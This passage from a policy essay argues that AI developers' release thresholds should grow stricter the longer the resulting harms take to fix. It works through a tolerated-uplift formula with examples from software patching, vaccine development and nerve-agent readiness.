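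The timing fits several explanations. By AISI's estimate of the lag, open models would have caught up with April's Mythos Preview between August and November, so attacks may have risen because defenders' head start was running out. In September, Anthropic also let the public use Fable to find flaws. The head start may also have caused some attacks, since defenders' discoveries led to more published patches for attackers to work backwards from. The UK centre described the attacks as unoriginal, which gives some reason to doubt that any of these was the main cause, but its report wasn't designed to separate them.

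Better evidence would come from comparing how often attackers exploited previously unknown flaws in programs that Glasswing partners searched and in similar programs that nobody searched. The comparison would have to allow for the partners' choice of especially important software, which attackers also prefer. Anthropic could also publish how often attackers independently found a flaw that Mythos had already reported, and whether users had installed the patch by then. The head start would be a reasonably clear success for a flaw that attackers found only after most users had the patch, and a failure for one they exploited before anyone had responded to Anthropic's report.

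## Whether release thresholds should scale with remediation speed

Anthropic limits its models more tightly in biology than in software, though it has not cited slow repair as a reason. A developer could adopt a rule that the longer a harm takes to fix, the less a released model may increase an attacker's chance of causing it.

No developer has adopted a release threshold that scales with remediation speed, but Commey gives a reason for something similar in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* The paper calls a capability threshold a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule, because two equally capable models may need different release policies if defenders can deploy fixes faster against one of them, or if attackers can more easily find a substitute for it. This argument does not settle how far a threshold should move.

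### A formula for tolerated uplift

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend working backwards from harm. A company or regulator first decides what likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. It then maps the routes by which an AI system could lead to that harm, and looks for the level of capability at which the risk would go over the limit. The following formula is a very simple version of that calculation, meant only as an illustration:

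tolerated uplift = accepted loss ÷ (attempts × loss per successful attempt before the fix)

Uplift here means the percentage points a model adds to an attempt's chance of success. An attempt is one effort to obtain a working means of attack, such as an exploit or a pathogen. The loss is all the harm the attack then does until the fix stops it.

Suppose society accepts an extra expected loss of $10 million a year from a model, attackers make 100 attempts a year, and each success costs $1 million a day until somebody fixes the weakness. If the fix takes 20 days, each success costs $20 million, so the model can raise the attackers' success rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. If the fix takes 200 days, the limit is 0.05 points. If the model would add 5 points without safeguards, they would have to remove 90% of that uplift in the first case and 99% in the second.

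The accepted loss is the hardest number to fill in. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework attaches no probability to any harm. Other industries do use numbers. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

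Those two British limits differ by a factor of 100, and an equally wide range of accepted losses for AI would make any single threshold from the formula very uncertain. But if a developer accepts the same loss from each of two weaknesses, that loss cancels out when their thresholds are compared. The formula is therefore better for comparing how strict two thresholds should be than for setting either one.

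### How the loss curve changes the threshold

If losses accumulate at a steady rate until the fix arrives, doubling the remediation time halves the tolerated uplift. If losses grow exponentially, the tolerated uplift is much more sensitive to remediation time. For example, if cases double every 30 days, cutting the wait for a vaccine from 326 days to 100 would prevent about 199 of every 200 new cases, so the tolerated uplift would rise about 200-fold.

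The table shows the effect of the same cut on different curves.

| How the loss grows | Rise in tolerated uplift if the fix takes 100 days instead of 326 |
|---|---|
| Steadily | About 3-fold |
| Doubling every 60 days | About 19-fold |
| Doubling every 30 days | About 200-fold |
| Doubling every 15.7 days, as in Guinea in 2014 | About 22,000-fold |
| Doubling every 30 days, but isolation stops new cases by day 150 | About 3-fold |
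| All at once, on the first day | None |

Nobody should take the figure for Guinea literally, but it shows how much the answer depends on a growth rate that planners can't know before an attack. The row with isolation matters more in practice. The formula should use the date of whichever response stops the harm first, which may not be the vaccine.

For a one-off harm, such as a single release of nerve agent, the threshold should depend on readiness to treat victims rather than on how fast a new antidote can be developed, because the victims will have died or recovered long before the antidote arrives. Suppose the right treatment saves everyone who gets it in time, and a city raises the share of victims it can treat in time from 20% to 80%. The share who die falls from 80% to 20%, so the tolerated uplift rises fourfold. A better antidote is still worth developing because it would help against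 later attacks, but that doesn't justify relaxing the threshold today.

All these figures hold the number of attempts fixed. In software, a flaw that stays open longer also gives more attackers time to exploit it. If attempts rise in proportion to remediation time, a fix that is ten times slower lowers the tolerated uplift about a hundredfold, even if each successful attack does damage at a constant rate.

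### Strictness and delay

A slow fix is a reason for a strict release threshold. People often treat it as a reason to delay release, but a delay helps only if defenders can finish a useful part of the fix in that time.

Suppose a developer can hold a model back for 90 days, defenders start work at once, and losses are steady. If the fix takes 100 days, only 10 days of exposure remain after release, and the tolerated uplift rises tenfold. If the fix takes ten years, the exposure falls from 3,650 days to 3,560, and the tolerated uplift rises by only 2.5%, so the developer needs almost the same threshold as without the delay. Commey's formula for head starts led to the same conclusion.

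Contagious disease complicates this because delaying a model's release by 90 days could prevent many cases. If cases double every 30 days, a vaccine that arrives on day 236 instead of day 326 prevents seven-eighths of them. But vaccine developers can use the delay only if they know which virus to expect, such as Bundibugyo before 2026, and if somebody pays for a vaccine candidate in the meantime.

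In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) draw the same contrast between software and biology. They suggest that defenders might have needed only a few weeks' lead for Mythos, whereas vaccines, resilient infrastructure and stocks of equipment take much longer. They don't think the United States can build its defences against biological weapons after developing the models that make such weapons easier to produce. For software, a few weeks is more likely to be enough for Mozilla than for volunteer projects or hospitals.

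The two decisions can therefore come out differently for weaknesses in the same field.

| Weakness | Strictness of the threshold | Value of a few months' delay | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a browser that updates itself | Looser | High, if the browser maker has the model | Timed head start |
| Flaw in a factory controller | Stricter | Some, since owners can disconnect machines | Head start, then lasting limits on attacks against such equipment |
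| Broken cryptographic method in wide use | Very strict | Low, unless owners have already begun replacing it | Early warning, with the method kept secret |
| New contagious virus | Very strict | Very low for a vaccine, higher for masks and disease monitoring | Lasting safeguards and vetted access |
| Nerve agent with known antidotes | Depends on readiness | High, if somebody pays for training and supplies | Lasting safeguards, with a funded plan for readiness |

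The "lasting" condition is hard to meet. Toner warns that a fixed level of ability soon becomes cheap to copy, and that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

If Toner is right, a vaccine that takes ten years will probably arrive after the restrictions have stopped working, however strict the threshold was. A strict threshold might still gain several years for measures that work against any virus, such as screening DNA orders.

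### Severity and the unremediated tail

Nobody seems to have published a critique of this exact proposal, so any objection without a named source is the author's own.

The formula multiplies severity by the time a harm takes to fix, so a developer that set its thresholds by severity alone would miss part of the total damage. Severity can still outweigh speed. A harm that does a hundred times as much damage per day but takes a tenth as long to fix does ten times as much damage in total, so it should have the stricter threshold. Shevlane and Dafoe also treat severity as a multiplier. In their framework, greater potential harm amplifies publication's effect on security, whether good or bad.

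Severity is also hard to measure separately from remediation speed. COVID-19's death toll, for example, partly reflects how long the vaccines took. A developer who used that death toll as the measure of severity, and then tightened the release threshold further because vaccines are slow, would be counting the delay twice.

Averages are a more serious problem, because they can leave out the instances that nobody fixes. Suppose 9% of instances, about the size of the tail in the Qualys data, stay open for a year, and the other 91% take three weeks on average to fix. Suppose also that attackers do steady damage to whatever is open. The average instance is then open for 7.4 weeks of that year, and the 9% account for nearly two thirds of the total exposure. A developer who used three weeks as the remediation time would set the threshold about two and a half times too loose. The formula therefore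 needs the whole curve of remaining exposure.

Who is in the tail also matters. Ee and Kraprayoon note that hospitals, utilities and port authorities chronically underinvest in security, and that they got by partly because skilled human attackers were scarce. Cheap AI attacks could quickly remove that protection, so past attack rates probably understate future losses in the tail. A regulator could also decide that some victims deserve more protection than others. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

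### One model with many abilities

Fable can look for flaws in a browser and answer questions about biological viruses. If a developer had to set one release threshold for the whole model, that threshold would depend on the ability whose harms take longest to repair. A harmless improvement in browser testing might then be delayed until a vaccine was available.

Anthropic set different safeguards for different subjects. It says the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it refined the biology filter. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes separate verification programmes for security teams and for life scientists, so a person can qualify for one kind of access without the other. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests going further by giving teams that respond to cyberattacks a model without abilities in biology or weapons, so that a malicious member couldn't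 misuse those abilities.

This reply works only while the developer controls the model. With open weights, the slowest repair does determine the release threshold, unless the developer can keep the dangerous ability out of the model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think the threshold for releasing an open-weight model may be prohibitively high.

Filters also depend on recognising a dangerous answer. Protein language models learn from protein sequences and propose new ones. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that filters can't reliably block dangerous proteins because researchers often don't know whether a proposed protein is dangerous. Even with ordinary questions, good and bad uses overlap. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

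### Substitutes and the choice of baseline

Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, argues that restricting the strongest models may become increasingly ineffective as open models catch up. The formula accounts for this, because uplift counts only what a model adds to the tools attackers have. If every relevant attacker already has an equally good model, the uplift is zero, and the developer can release its own however long repairs take.

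Attackers rarely all have a substitute for a withheld model. Commey examines a state that does. Withholding the model leaves that state as capable as before and deprives defenders of a tool, so it makes sense only if it prevents enough misuse by others or avoids a large enough lasting loss. Commey also shows that severe casual misuse or a large irreversible loss can make controlled access the better policy, no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Harms that take years to repair are the most likely to meet that condition. Shevlane and Dafoe note that states may be able to discover almost anything for themselves, but they advise considering all possible wrongdoers, since many have far less talent and computing power.

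The measured uplift also depends on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that developers use different baselines for their models. Suppose an attempt has a 2% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 5% with existing AI models and 5.3% with a new one. The uplift is 3.3 points over the 2021 tools and 0.3 points over existing models, so a developer with a limit of 0.5 points would withhold the model using the first baseline and release it using the second. Ten successive releases that each added 0.3 points would add 3 points in total, though each would be under the limit.

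A developer should publish figures for both baselines, because they serve different purposes. The newer baseline shows whether withholding this particular model would achieve anything, and the older one shows how much danger has built up since 2021, which a government needs to know when deciding how much to spend on defence.

### Whether release speeds up repair

Aspen Digital wants the US government to help defenders get AI models, and the training to use them, instead of restricting access. The Lawfare article makes a similar case for protein models, which scientists already use to find drugs, so shutting them down would weaken the country's ability to respond to an attack. If release shortens remediation time, a threshold based on remediation time before release would be too strict.

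The formula gives a rough test of this argument. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of success without the new model and would have a 15% chance after its public release. Suppose also that losses accumulate at a steady rate until remediation. The release then reduces total harm only if it cuts remediation time by more than a third.

Some software companies might manage that with their own code, as early customers of Claude Security appear to have done. It is less likely for software in general, and Aspen Digital itself warns that giving defenders models without the capacity to check the results "delivers noise without signal".

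For most vaccines, faster design looks unable to cut losses by a third. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took two days to design, and saving those days would have reduced losses by 0.6% if they accrued at a steady rate, or by about 4.5% if they doubled every 30 days. The case for release is stronger for a disease like HIV, where design is the obstacle, but the developer can help vetted researchers without giving the same help to everyone. However, vetting might exclude the scientist who would have found the answer.

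### Past speeds in a changing world

Most of the available repair times date from before AI was good at finding flaws or designing proteins. Aspen Digital cites a public dashboard, the Zero Day Clock, on which the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack has already fallen below one day. *Asymmetry by Design* expected AI to shorten this time and help attackers find more flaws. But AI might also eventually shorten vaccine trials. A threshold based on old figures could therefore be too lax or too strict.

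Underestimating remediation time does more harm when losses grow quickly. Suppose planners expect a fix in 200 days and it takes 326. The damage is 1.6 times what they expected if losses are steady, but more than 18 times if losses double every 30 days. For contagious diseases, a developer should therefore plan for the slow end of the range and relax the threshold only after a faster process has delivered a real countermeasure. In software, new data arrive within months, so a developer can use a middle estimate and correct it at the next release.

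### Who pays for slow patching

Software vendors already bear too little of the losses from slow patching, as Arora, Telang and Xu pointed out, and a lenient release threshold can make this worse. If a developer releases a powerful model because patches are usually quick, a slow vendor's customers bear the losses, and neither the developer nor the vendor has much reason to change.

A strict threshold can also reward vendors for patching slowly. A vendor that expects AI companies to hold back their models until it has patched its software can take its time, while everyone who would have used the models has to wait. No choice of threshold removes this weakness of the proposal.

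Developers should still use the repair times that people actually achieve, because a patient can't make a hospital's supplier work faster. Pressure on vendors has to come from elsewhere, such as publication deadlines or legal liability. Liability also matters for AI developers because, as Commey notes, a developer can ignore the cost of misuse when liability is weak. Penalties would do little for a small hospital that can't hire security staff. It needs practical help of the kind Ee and Kraprayoon propose.

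### A rule for release decisions

A developer could apply the proposal to the few weaknesses where a new model most improves an attacker's chances. Aspen Digital describes a CISA directive that could help identify these weaknesses in software. The directive ranks flaws by how exposed the affected system is, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage a successful attack would do.

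For each weakness, the developer would estimate the uplift that remains after safeguards and compare it with the tolerated uplift, using cautious figures for both. If the uplift is within the limit, the developer can release the model in that form. If not, it would ask whether defenders could finish the fix before attackers are likely to find a substitute. If so, it would give defenders a timed head start with published targets; otherwise, it would keep that ability behind lasting safeguards or vetted access. Before publishing weights, it would compare the model's uplift without safeguards with the limit for the slowest fix.

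The developer shouldn't supply all the figures. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and they consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. Commey asks developers to study substitutes and the effect of malicious retraining, and asks the security community to measure the time from access to a tested patch. The table extends this division of work to biology and chemistry.

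| Quantity | Who should measure or set it | What should reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift, with and without safeguards | The developer, with outside evaluators | Somebody finds a way round the safeguards |
| Substitutes available to attackers | Government AI institutes and the developer | A rival publishes comparable weights, or the cost of running them falls sharply |
| Share protected over time, including the tail | Security agencies and software makers; health agencies; ambulance services | Defenders reach a published target or miss it |
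| Loss curve and likely number of attempts | Security and health agencies | An attack spreads faster than expected, or attempts rise |
| Accepted loss | Regulators, after public consultation | Lawmakers or regulators change the limit |

Several of the events in the last column come from Commey, who proposes that any one of them should trigger a review without waiting for the next generation of models.

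Governments also need to hear about dangerous abilities early enough to prepare. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that executives who discovered a dangerous biological ability in a model might hesitate to report it if no law required them to, particularly after the government's abrupt order against Fable. SecureBio proposes protecting developers from liability if they submit models to independent testing and address the risks it finds. That would encourage testing, but if the protection were too broad, developers would have less reason to be careful.

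Uplift is hardest to measure in biology, where the limit should be strictest. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them, and that companies should mainly rely on capability tests for now. A developer could follow that advice by using the formula to decide how much stricter its threshold should be for biology than for software, and then testing each model against fixed capability levels.

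A review should be able to loosen a limit as well as tighten it. If a government bought enough vaccine against a particular virus and showed in a drill that it could deliver the doses within days, the developer could let its model help more with research on that virus. The limits on helping with research into other viruses would not change.
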